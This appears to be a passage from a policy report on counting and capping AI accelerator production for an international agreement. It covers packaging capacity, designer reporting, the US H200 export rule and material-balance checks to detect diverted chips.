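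Bonding determines which dies and memory stacks belong to each accelerator, and cutting the wafer separates the accelerators into modules that inspectors can count. Some modules fail later, so the number of working accelerators is final only after the last test.

Packaging is hard to undo. One mistake can ruin a unit at a cost of hundreds or thousands of dollars, according to Domino Theory's *Taiwanese Packaging Ecosystem Adjusts to AI Boom*. The exceptions are packages that intermediaries built so that buyers in China could remove the HBM.

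Nvidia's Blackwell generation uses a newer version, CoWoS-L. Its interposer is mostly wiring layers without silicon underneath, and small silicon chips inside it provide the densest connections. TSMC has mass-produced these interposers since 2024, at 3.5 times the area of the largest die a scanner can print.

### What inspectors could record

For each package, a plant could record the identities of the logic dies and memory stacks, the interposer design, the test result and a serial number. The record for a Rubin would list two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. No earlier production step could supply this record, because neither the foundry nor the memory maker knows which dies and stacks will be packaged together.

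A number printed on the lid would not be enough, since a smuggler could grind it off or copy it. Chipmakers can also write a number into fuses on a logic die, where test equipment can read it. If the package record linked the two numbers, an inspector who found an accelerator in a data centre could check both against the factory's list. Scher and Thiergart propose a chain of custody in which these serial numbers would connect the logic and memory records.

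Interposer orders give inspectors some notice of what a plant is about to make. A silicon interposer generally fits one processor design, because its wiring depends on the number, size and position of the dies and stacks, as Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* explains. Inspectors who saw an order for 10,000 interposer wafers could therefore tell which product to expect and how much HBM each package has room for. They would learn less from CoWoS-L orders, because TSMC can use the same small connecting chips in several products.

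Inspectors can tell accelerators from server processors more easily at packaging than at the foundry, because most accelerators have HBM beside the logic. But Groq's and Cerebras's chips have no HBM and need no interposer, so an agreement would have to count them at the foundry.

### From interposer wafers to packages

The number of working packages from a given number of interposer wafers is

packages = wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

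Epoch AI estimates the number of packages per wafer from the size of each accelerator's interposer and how many fit on the wafer. An interposer 3.5 times the size of a full 858 mm² die has an area of about 3,000 mm², equal to a square with sides of about 55 mm. With a 3 mm margin at the wafer's edge, 13 of these squares fit in a straight grid and 15 fit in staggered rows. The usable area would be enough for 22, but large squares fit badly on a round wafer.

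Epoch AI puts the yield of CoWoS-S at 95 to 99 percent and that of CoWoS-L somewhat lower. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, May 2026) gives a figure above 98 percent for TSMC. The table shows what 10,000 interposer wafers would produce.

| Packaging yield | 13 packages per wafer | 15 packages per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 123,500 | 142,500 |
| 98% | 127,400 | 147,000 |
| 99% | 128,700 | 148,500 |

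The wafer layout affects the accelerator count more than the packaging yield does, and inspectors could determine the layout by looking at one wafer. Once they know it, the whole range of packaging yields changes the count by only about 4 percent. At the foundry, the plausible range of yields, 50 to 85 percent, changes the number of good dies by 70 percent.

High yields also make it harder to hide accelerators among the rejects. At a 98 percent yield, a plant that starts a million packages rejects about 20,000, compared with 300,000 of every million dies at a foundry with a 70 percent yield. Twenty thousand is few enough for inspectors to check each package and watch it being destroyed.

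A forecast by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, gives a rough check on the number of packages per wafer. According to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8 percent of the 26 million high-end cloud accelerators shipping in 2027, or about 22.3 million. It expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers that year, which implies about 10 accelerators per wafer. That is below 13 partly because some wafers will carry server processors, and probably also because interposers are getting larger.

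### How much capacity there is

Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. In October 2026, TrendForce cited more than 106,000 a month for that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, while Taiwan's *China Times* expected more than 130,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026).

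At 13 packages per wafer and a yield of 98 percent, the gap between those estimates is about 300,000 packages a month. An agreement could not rely on outside estimates of capacity, so inspectors would need TSMC's own records.

The forecasts for 2027 range from 200,000 wafers a month in the *China Times* to 227,000 in the figures TrendForce cites. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a similar number but attributes it to market chatter.

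Testing could slow this growth. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. The number of test machines and the hours they run limit how many Rubins a plant can finish, so inspectors could use these figures as a check.

### Who else can package accelerators

TSMC's own packaging plants are mainly in Taiwan, including those in Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung, Chiayi and Tainan. DIGITIMES forecasts that other companies will package 14.2 percent of high-end accelerators in 2027, so a count that covered only TSMC would miss about 3.7 million that year.

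| Company | Main sites for this work | Method | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | CoWoS | 200,000 to 227,000 wafers a month in 2027 |
| ASE, with its subsidiary SPIL | Taiwan | Similar to CoWoS | 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 |
| Amkor | Arizona and South Korea | Similar to CoWoS | 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 |
| Intel | New Mexico and Malaysia | EMIB | Google reportedly plans more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 |
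| Powertech | Taiwan | Panels instead of wafers | AMD server processors from the second half of 2027 |

The overflow to ASE and Amkor consists mainly of server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera. DIGITIMES expects the two packagers' CoWoS-type work to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 figure. If they later switched all 65,000 wafers a month to accelerators with 3.5-reticle interposers, they could package about 800,000 of them a month. The switch would take time because they would first have to qualify their lines for each accelerator.

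Amkor is growing through two kinds of contract, which would leave different records. In June 2026 it signed a 10-year agreement with TSMC (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). TSMC will buy packaging and testing services from Amkor (Evertiq, *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US*, 2026), so both companies should have a record of each package. Nvidia also has agreements with Amkor worth $3 billion, including advance payments, for capacity in Arizona and South Korea. TSMC may have no record of the packages Amkor makes under those agreements, even if it supplied the dies.

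ASE is also expanding. In *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand*, Wang (2026) treats the TSMC-Amkor deal as a challenge to ASE's market share.

Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) needs no interposer. It puts small silicon bridges into the substrate only where two dies need dense connections. TSMC's CoWoS lines are sold out through 2027, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). In late 2026 Intel announced that a first customer had finished a design for EMIB-T, the newest version of EMIB. Intel did not name the customer, but World Journal reports speculation that the chip is Google's next TPU.

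Microsoft was the first company to commit publicly to EMIB for its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. The dies can still come from TSMC, according to Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft will EMIB von Intel Foundry verwenden*. In that case, TSMC could count the dies but would not handle the finished accelerators.

TSMC is developing CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels in place of round wafers and could change the unit of count. Its chairman told shareholders that production could scale within years (Chen, 2026, *TSMC chair says CoPoS could scale within years*). A panel 300 mm square would hold 25 of the 55 mm interposers, compared with 13 to 15 on a round wafer of the same width. A limit on interposer wafers would not cover panels or EMIB, so an agreement should count packages, which every method produces.

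### Whether packaging is quicker and cheaper to set up than a foundry

Recent growth suggests that packaging capacity can expand faster than logic wafer production. According to Epoch AI, CoWoS capacity rose about fivefold in 2024 and 2025, from a starting level of between 13,000 and 16,000 wafers a month. TSMC's quarterly output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rose by a factor of about 2.3 between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Part of the difference reflects demand, since AI companies were short of packaging but not of logic wafers.

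If a building is ready, the main wait is for equipment. In July 2026, Chen reported equipment lead times of at least seven to nine months. A new site takes longer. Amkor expects to build the second phase of its Arizona campus between late 2027 and the end of 2029, while TSMC allows about four years from the start of construction to commercial production at its proposed foundry in Texas.

Packaging capacity can take years to add. Intel started building a plant in Penang, Malaysia, in 2021, but its first phase began operating only in late 2026. Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion more on equipment and automation there in 2027 and 2028.

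Packaging plants also cost less to build than leading-edge fabs, though they are no longer cheap. Amkor's whole Arizona campus will cost about $12 billion for 93,000 square metres of cleanroom, while a 2 nm production line for 20,000 wafers a month costs an estimated $25 billion to $35 billion. Amkor has not said how many wafers the campus will handle, so the two costs can't be compared per accelerator.

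Companies can buy packaging equipment more easily than they can gain the experience to use it well. Even TSMC had low yields when it introduced CoWoS-L for Blackwell, until a mask change fixed the problem in late 2024. Domino Theory's *Advanced Packaging Is the Latest AI Bottleneck* reports that fewer companies can do the work as packages become more complex. A newcomer could probably copy the simpler kind of CoWoS within a few years, but would have trouble with the largest packages.

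### Counting, capping and denying access at the packaging plant

Packaging is the best single production step for counting accelerators. Packaging plants handle finished units, their yields are high enough that few units could be hidden as defects, and AI chips already account for most CoWoS output. Counting would still require inspectors at every packager that can attach high-bandwidth memory. The US list of approved outsourced assembly and test companies could serve as an initial register of packagers.

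A cap would work as long as packaging stays scarce. TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). DIGITIMES expects demand of about 180,000 wafers a month in 2027. If an agreement froze TSMC at its 2026 level of 106,000 to 130,000 wafers a month, and froze the other packagers as well, 28 to 41 percent of that demand would go unmet.

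The shortage of packaging capacity may not last beyond 2027. If capacity rises steadily during that year, both sets of forecasts imply an average of about 165,000 wafers a month, still below forecast demand, but 200,000 or more by the end of the year. A cap on capacity at that level would have no effect until demand exceeded it, whereas the effect of a quota on packages would not depend on spare capacity.

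A quota on the number of packages has a loophole because packages are growing. Intel can now make packages eight times the size of the largest die and aims for more than 12 times by 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps* describes planned accelerators 12 times the size of the largest die, with more than 24 HBM stacks. Such a package would count as one chip but have at least three times as many stacks as a Rubin. Inspectors could correct for this by setting the quota in TPP and using the package record to work out how much of it each unit uses.

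Stopping packaging would reduce the supply of accelerators within about two months, sooner than stopping the foundry would. But the foundry and the memory makers would keep producing dies and HBM, which a company could store and package quickly once the halt ended. Inspectors would therefore have to seal the stored dies and HBM or stop production at the earlier steps too.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that CoWoS has no alternative of comparable scale or yield. That is truer of 2026 than of 2028, when Google expects Intel to package millions of TPUs. A government that blocked a buyer from TSMC's packaging would then also have to persuade ASE, Amkor and Intel to refuse that buyer. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, some of the basic know-how has also spread because AMD licensed packaging technology to the Chinese firm Tongfu.

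The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to slow this spread by including advanced-packaging and test machines among the equipment it controls. That would help with new plants but not with machines already in use. A secret packaging plant would still need logic dies and HBM, so governments that want to deny a buyer accelerators would do better to control those parts.

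## Accelerator designers and the cloud companies' own chip programmes

A packaging plant can list the parts in each accelerator. The designer can also report how fast the chip runs, what the designer ordered from every other supplier, and who received the finished product, a combination of information that no factory has.

### What designers know

A chip's speed is hard to judge from its die because Nvidia sells the same die design at several speeds. The H20, a slowed version for China, uses the same die design as the H100, but its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368 instead of 15,824. A million good dies could therefore provide the TPP of a million H100s or of only about 150,000, and the foundry's die count would be the same. Nvidia, however, knows which dies went into which model.

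Nvidia can also see every order for a product such as Rubin, while TSMC, SK Hynix and Amkor each see only their own part.

The designer's knowledge of buyers is less complete. Many data centres get Nvidia chips in servers from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, so the first buyer Nvidia records may be the server maker. A 2023 estimate cited by Epoch AI put Nvidia's own sales of complete servers at only about a fifth of its data-centre revenue.

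### Chips for sale and chips for own use

Nvidia and AMD are merchant sellers, meaning they design accelerators to sell to others. Each chip counts as inventory until a customer buys it, when it brings in revenue. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, and public accounts contain much less information about these chips.

| Designer | Accelerator | Main outside partner | What the public can see |
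|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Data-centre GPUs | None | Revenue, inventory and some unit totals |
| AMD | Instinct | None | Revenue combined with server processors, and inventory |
| Google | TPU | Broadcom | Broadcom's revenue from all its custom chips |
| Amazon | Trainium | Marvell and Alchip | One unit total, and large data-centre sites |
| Meta | MTIA | Broadcom | A statement that it has deployed "hundreds of thousands" |
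| Microsoft | Maia | Little public information | Very little |

Google plans the overall design of a TPU. Broadcom turns that design into a physical layout, has TSMC make the chips, and sells them to Google. These sales therefore appear in Broadcom's accounts, together with its sales to other customers. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, reportedly does similar work on some newer TPUs, so Broadcom's accounts will cover less of Google's supply.

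Amazon does more of the design work itself. It owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs, and the work it gives Marvell and Alchip is worth much less to them than TPUs are to Broadcom. A cloud company that did all the design work and ordered directly from TSMC would buy wafers, memory and packaging, but nobody would sell an accelerator. Amazon reports income from renting out its chips, and said Trainium2 revenue grew 150 percent in the third quarter of 2025. But rental income depends on prices and use as well as the number of chips.

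Accelerator designers and cloud companies are starting to overlap. Google and Broadcom decided to sell TPUs directly to outside companies, including the AI developer Anthropic, with deliveries likely to begin in 2026. An agreement that counted only sold accelerators would include those TPUs but miss identical ones that Google kept.

### Estimating chips from company accounts

Epoch AI's estimates show how much an outsider can learn without any reporting duty. For Nvidia, the researchers start with the revenue it reports each quarter from data-centre computing products, then divide it among models using remarks from earnings calls:

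chips of one model = (revenue × share from hardware × share from that model) ÷ average price

Estimates of chip numbers based on revenue depend heavily on the assumed price. Epoch estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion outside China from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, through October 2025. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000.

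Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined total was only about 2 percent too low, but its figure for Blackwell, the newer and faster chip, was 15 percent too low. If a Blackwell GPU counts as 2.5 H100s, the model's estimate of total computing capacity was about 7 percent too low.

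Even Nvidia's figure for Blackwell shipments needed interpretation. Huang's slide gave 6 million GPUs because he counted each of the two dies in a package as a GPU. A reader who missed the note explaining this would have counted twice as many packages as Nvidia shipped.

Inventory figures reveal unsold chips. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods and another $8.8 billion of unfinished ones. Companies record inventory at the cost of making it, which Epoch AI estimates at $3,480 for an H200, so $1 billion of H200 inventory represents about 290,000 chips. At a price of $25,000 each, $1 billion of sales represents only 40,000.

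Accounting losses can also help in counting chips. After the United States blocked H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. At Epoch's estimated cost per chip, that comes to 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range others had reported.

AMD's inventory is much less informative because the company also makes processors for PCs and servers. Epoch assumes that AI accelerators make up 15 to 70 percent of it, so AMD's $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026 would have included accelerators that cost between $375 million and $1.75 billion to make.

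#### Google and Amazon

Epoch's estimate for Google starts from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom took in about $13 billion from custom accelerators in its 2025 financial year, and Epoch attributes roughly $12 billion of this to TPUs. Part of the evidence for Google's share comes from Meta. Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board, so Meta had to disclose that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, which Epoch could subtract.

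Nobody publishes the price of a TPU. Epoch estimates what each version costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

price = cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Epoch estimates the margin at 50 to 65 percent. At the lower margin, a TPU that cost $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000, and a billion dollars of revenue would represent 100,000 chips. At the higher margin, the same TPU would sell for about $14,300, and a billion dollars would represent 70,000 chips.

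The mix of TPU versions affects estimates of computing capacity even more than estimates of chip numbers. In January 2026, on advice from experts, Epoch AI changed its estimates to assume that Google had moved to newer TPUs earlier than previously thought. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5 percent and their computing capacity by 36 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

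Amazon's output is the hardest to estimate. In early January 2026, Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, mainly from satellite images of two data-centre sites and assumptions about what share of the chips they held. A month later, Amazon said that it had "1.4 million chips landed", so Epoch's estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8. It is unclear whether "landed" means delivered or already in use. Epoch's estimate of how many older Trainium and Inferentia chips Amazon made in 2024 still ranges from 200,000 to 1 million.

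These results match the confidence levels stated in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which are highest for Nvidia and lowest for Amazon. Most of its 90 percent intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times that estimate. Under a cap of one million chips, a designer could make 400,000 extra without the estimate clearly showing a breach. The intervals also depend on ranges that Epoch chose for prices, margins and product mix, so a bad assumption can put the true number outside them.

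Some chips are missing from the estimates altogether. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch's methodology page later gave about 20 million. Epoch compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, which usually gives much the same ratios as TPP. It thinks the designers it doesn't track account for less than 10 percent of the world's stock, which could be as many as 2 million H100-equivalents.

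Public accounts also appear after the chips exist. To estimate how many parts Amazon used in late 2025, Epoch had to guess how many Trainium2 chips Amazon would ship in early 2026. Shipments had grown by about 17 percent a quarter, so Epoch assumed the same growth would continue and projected 390,000. An estimate made this way would miss a designer's decision to build more chips before a limit took effect.

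### What a designer would have to report

Requiring designers to report their chip numbers would remove most of this guesswork. They already know the numbers, and the Chinese designer Cambricon publishes some of its own. It disclosed that it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, which implies that about 10,200 went into stock. But these figures cover all its products, and Epoch estimates that more than a third of the chips it sold in 2024 were small processors that brought in about half a percent of its revenue. Reports would therefore need separate figures for each model.

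| Entry, for each model | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|
| TPP, memory size and speed, link speed and peak power | An independent laboratory |
| Wafers ordered and received, by mask set | Foundry |
| HBM bought and where the memory maker sent it | Memory makers |
| Packages finished, failed and destroyed | Packaging and testing companies |
| Chips in stock and their location | Inspectors on site |
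| First buyer, or the data centre that received chips for own use | Buyer or data-centre operator |

The report would also need fixed definitions. It should count packages rather than dies, state whether the chips counted are finished, delivered or installed, and give the date of the count. Without these definitions, even a true statement can easily mislead, as with Huang's 6 million GPUs and Amazon's "landed" chips.

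Google and Broadcom should both report on TPUs. Google knows how fast each chip runs and which data centre received it, while Broadcom knows what it ordered from TSMC. If only Google reported, inspectors would depend on a company that may never have seen the production records.

An honest designer can still report false numbers, because it doesn't own the factories that make its chips. If a packager listed good accelerators as failures and sold them, Nvidia would unknowingly report too few. A dishonest designer could leave out a whole model or understate its speed. Nvidia would find that hard to keep up if inspectors also had figures from TSMC and the memory makers, which would have made and charged for the missing parts. The suppliers' figures matter most for chips that a cloud company designs and keeps, because there are no buyer's records to check against the company's own.

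### The H200 rule of January 2026

The United States has tried to limit accelerators through the companies that sell them. From October 2022, its default was to refuse licences to export the fastest data-centre chips to China. Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced the default refusal with case-by-case review for some chips.

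The Federal Register (2026) rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, the other example in the rule, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Rubin is far above the limits.

To get the easier review, the seller has to certify several things about its supply:

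- **American customers first.** Exports will not delay existing or new American orders for the seller's advanced chips.
- **Foundry capacity.** Production for China will not take capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States.
- **Volume.** The total TPP exported to China and Macau will be no more than half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The comparison covers the same product, from its first commercial shipment there until the licence application.

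The seller must also state how many units it has shipped in the United States, give the chip's specifications and explain any change to them since launch. It must describe the buyer's security measures and list customers in China and seven other countries who will use the chips remotely. A laboratory headquartered in the United States with no stake in the deal then tests a sample it selects from each batch.

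The volume condition limits Nvidia's H200 exports to China to half the number it has shipped to American customers, so the limit rises with American sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export 500,000 to China. Chips for data centres in other countries count towards neither total, so the rule doesn't limit how many H200s Nvidia makes.

The foundry condition depends on information that no designer fully has. Nvidia could meet it easily while it was selling the roughly 700,000 H200s it already had in stock, because these needed no new wafers. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (March 2026) reported that Nvidia was restarting production. New H200s use the same process family as Blackwell, so the two compete for wafers. Nvidia can show that its own American customers are not waiting longer, but only TSMC can tell whether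 another designer's American order lost its place in the queue.

Saif Khan, a former White House technology official who wrote the 2021 study of semiconductor supply chains, estimated that the rule would allow about 2 million chips, according to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. That is half of the 4 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold outside China. Some of those went to countries other than the United States, so Nvidia's actual limit was probably lower. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, doubted that the government could enforce the cap.

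#### What happened to the sales

The US government then limited how many chips each buyer could purchase. By May 2026 it had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or up to about 750,000 in all, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200s.

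China let in some chips over the following months, and several large internet companies got about 10,000 each. But CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 were still in Hong Kong in early November. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington would regard these chips as exported even though few of the intended users had them.

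Nvidia's accounts showed little sign of this stockpile. It reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At the $22,000 to $30,000 that Epoch assumed for a Hopper GPU in 2025, that is about 80,000 to 110,000 chips. Unless Nvidia sold the chips very cheaply, it must have recorded the other sales in different quarters or still owned many of the chips.

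On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). It gave no reason, and it did not say whether the halt was permanent (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly asked for more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which fall outside the H200 rule and have a total list price of over $35 billion. A limit on one model can therefore shift demand to another from the same designer, which is a reason to set a designer's quota in TPP across all its products.

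An agreement could reuse the rule's list of specifications and its independent tests, though China is unlikely to accept laboratories that only the United States can approve. The ratio is less useful because it compares exports with sales to American customers, and Google makes no sale when it moves a TPU into its own data centre.

### What a limit on designers can achieve

The main advantage of working through designers is that one government has authority over most of them. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Broadcom are all headquartered in the United States. The US government could require reports from these seven companies without waiting for Taiwan or South Korea, and the reports would cover nearly all accelerators made outside China's supply chain. It could also limit how many chips each company orders. But other governments, especially China's, would have to trust American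 figures until they could check them against the factories' records.

A chip design is easier to move than a factory because it is a set of files, which a company can license, sell or transfer to a subsidiary abroad. Moving production to another foundry is slower because engineers have to redo the physical layout and order new masks. A reporting duty should therefore apply to the chip as well as the company. Otherwise, a designer could avoid it by moving its headquarters while TSMC kept making the same chip.

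New designers also appear. Cambricon sold about 25,000 of its main accelerator in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025, and it reportedly aimed to produce 500,000 accelerators in 2026. Broadcom is adding customers. The bank HSBC expected Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to be 78 percent in 2026, compared with the roughly 90 percent that Epoch uses for 2025.

Entering the market is still difficult. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, but by the middle of the year it had written off $361 million of Gaudi inventory. A register of designers would need regular updates, but few newcomers would matter at first. The register could start from the American list of approved designers.

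The larger problem is that a designer can refuse to sell its own chips but can't stop a factory from making chips for other companies. If Nvidia halved its orders under a quota, TSMC could offer the freed wafers and packaging to AMD, Broadcom's customers or a company that had never filed a report. Even a quota that covered every registered designer would leave unregistered companies free to take the capacity.

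The United States already puts a similar duty on foundries and packaging companies through its licensing rule of November 2026. An agreement could likewise forbid foundries from starting accelerator wafers for any designer that has not registered and reported.

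## Comparing counts between production steps to detect diversion

The foundry, memory makers, packagers and designer would each send inspectors figures about the same accelerators. Any of these figures could be mistaken or false, but because parts pass from one company to the next, inspectors can check whether the number one company sent matches the number the next received. Diverting dies, memory or finished chips from the declared route to an undeclared user should make the two figures differ.

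Nuclear inspectors already work this way. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how governments declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors regularly check the accounts at declared sites with their own measurements. For each site and period, they calculate a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

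A result well above zero means that someone lost, stole or mismeasured material. A big reprocessing plant handles tonnes of plutonium a year, much of it dissolved in acid, so a 1 percent measurement error amounts to tens of kilograms. The IAEA considers about 8 kg enough for a bomb. Dies and memory stacks, however, are separate objects, so inspectors could in principle count them exactly.

### The balance for dies and for memory

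For logic dies, the balance runs from the foundry to the packaging plant:

gap in dies = good dies shipped − dies put into packages − dies scrapped − increase in stock

The balance for HBM has the same form:

gap in HBM = stacks shipped − stacks put into packages − stacks scrapped − increase in stock

Stock includes everything that designers, packagers and warehouses hold, and parts in transit. Both gaps should be zero. A positive gap means parts have gone missing. A negative gap means packagers used more parts than the suppliers declared, so it could expose a foundry that secretly made extra dies and sent them to an ordinary packaging plant.

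### A year's output of a two-die accelerator

Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks, according to Epoch AI. In a hypothetical year of making an accelerator with the same layout, the foundry declares 500,000 wafers, with 60 dies on each and a yield of 70 percent, or 21 million good dies. The packaging plant declares that it started 10 million packages and 98 percent worked, so 9.8 million accelerators left the plant.

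| Declared for the year | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped by the foundry or the memory makers | 21,000,000 | 82,000,000 |
| Put into packages | 20,000,000 | 80,000,000 |
| Scrapped before packaging | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Increase in stock | 800,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose someone removes 400,000 good dies from a warehouse, enough for 200,000 accelerators. Inspectors then find that the stock has grown by 400,000 dies instead of 800,000, so the die balance has a gap of 400,000. The HBM balance still comes to zero.

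The dies can't be used in this product without memory, so the thief would also need 1.6 million memory stacks. If those came from the declared supply, inspectors would find four stacks missing for every missing die, the same ratio as in the finished accelerator. A shortage of dies alone might be a bookkeeping error, but shortages of both parts in that ratio would be very hard to explain innocently.

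The same 200,000 accelerators could disappear in other ways, and some of them leave both balances at zero.

| Diversion | Gap in dies | Gap in HBM | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good dies leave a warehouse | 400,000 | 0 | Die balance |
| HBM stacks leave a warehouse | 0 | 1.6 million | HBM balance |
| The foundry records good dies as faulty | 0 | 0 | Retests of rejected dies |
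| The foundry prints about 9,500 undeclared wafers | 0 | 0 | Deliveries of blank wafers and scanner exposure counts |
| The packager records working packages as failed | 0 | 0 | Retests of failed packages |

The foundry could hide 400,000 good dies by declaring a yield of 70 percent when the true yield was 71.3 percent, and both figures would look plausible. But whoever received those dies would still need HBM for them, so the HBM balance can reveal the foundry's false report if the memory makers are honest.

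False failures at the packaging plant are more dangerous because the dies and the memory are already together. The plant could hide the diversion by declaring a yield of 96 percent instead of 98, which is still normal for the simpler kind of CoWoS, and both balances would close.

### How large a diversion has to be

Comparing counts between production steps can miss diverted chips because inspectors would rely partly on estimates, samples and company records. An error of 5 percent in a count of 10 million chips could hide the diversion of 500,000.

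In a balance, the errors of all the entries combine. If they are independent, the standard error of the gap is

σ(gap) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²)

where the four terms are the standard errors for shipments, packaging, scrap and stock. Suppose inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 percent of honest years and want to notice a real diversion 95 percent of the time. The diversion then has to be about 3.3 times σ(gap).

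| Standard error of the shipping and packaging counts | Standard error of the gap | Smallest diversion that inspectors would reliably notice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 million dies | 4.8 million dies, or 2.4 million accelerators |
| 1% | 293,000 dies | 970,000 dies, or 480,000 accelerators |
| 0.1% | 29,000 dies | 97,000 dies, or 48,000 accelerators |

The counts of stock and scrap would be less exact, but these quantities are so much smaller that the errors would hardly affect the result. With 1 percent errors, inspectors would have only about a 40 percent chance of noticing the theft of 400,000 dies, while with 0.1 percent errors they would almost certainly notice it.

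Combining the two balances lowers the threshold at 1 percent from about 480,000 accelerators to 340,000, if a diverter takes dies and HBM in matching amounts and the errors in the two balances are independent. Adding up several years also helps, because a steady diversion grows in proportion to time while random errors partly cancel. After four years, inspectors could detect a yearly diversion half as large. But the government would learn of the diversion four years late, and adding up years wouldn't help if the foundry miscounted in the same direction every year.

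### Delays between the steps

An accelerator, its dies and its memory appear in the records at different times. Epoch AI now assumes that the foundry completes a logic die about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold (range 8 to 14) and that packagers commit HBM about 8 weeks before the sale (range 8 to 16). An earlier Epoch AI analysis assumed 16 weeks for logic and 8 for packaging.

Much of the difference probably comes from which event the researchers date. The current method uses the date the wafer is completed, because Epoch derives wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, which follows shipments. The earlier analysis simply used the date the die was made. Inspectors would also have to choose which event to date, because their totals will never balance if one column counts wafers at the start of production and another counts them at shipment.

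Delays between steps don't distort the comparison while output is constant, because the pipeline holds as many dies at the end of the year as at the start. They do when output grows. If the foundry in the example doubled its output from 270,000 to 540,000 good dies a week over the year, the number of dies waiting for packaging would grow by 540,000 with a two-week wait and by nearly 2.2 million with an eight-week wait. An inspector who assumed two weeks when the real wait was eight would wrongly conclude that 1.6 million dies were missing. This kind of growth is realistic, since Epoch estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity went from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month during 2025.

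Nuclear inspectors don't need to estimate the delay because they have operators count their stock on a set date. Chip companies could do the same. On that date, each would list the dies and stacks it held, including those inside machines, and inspectors would check a sample.

A yearly count would be too slow, though. A packager can turn diverted dies into accelerators in about eight weeks, so someone who took them just after one annual count would have working chips long before the next. Monthly counts would also be more sensitive to a sudden theft. In the example, the foundry ships about 1.75 million dies a month, and with errors of 1 percent inspectors could reliably notice a loss of about 80,000. To catch a thief who took only a few thousand a month, they would have to rely on the running total.

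### What outsiders can achieve without access

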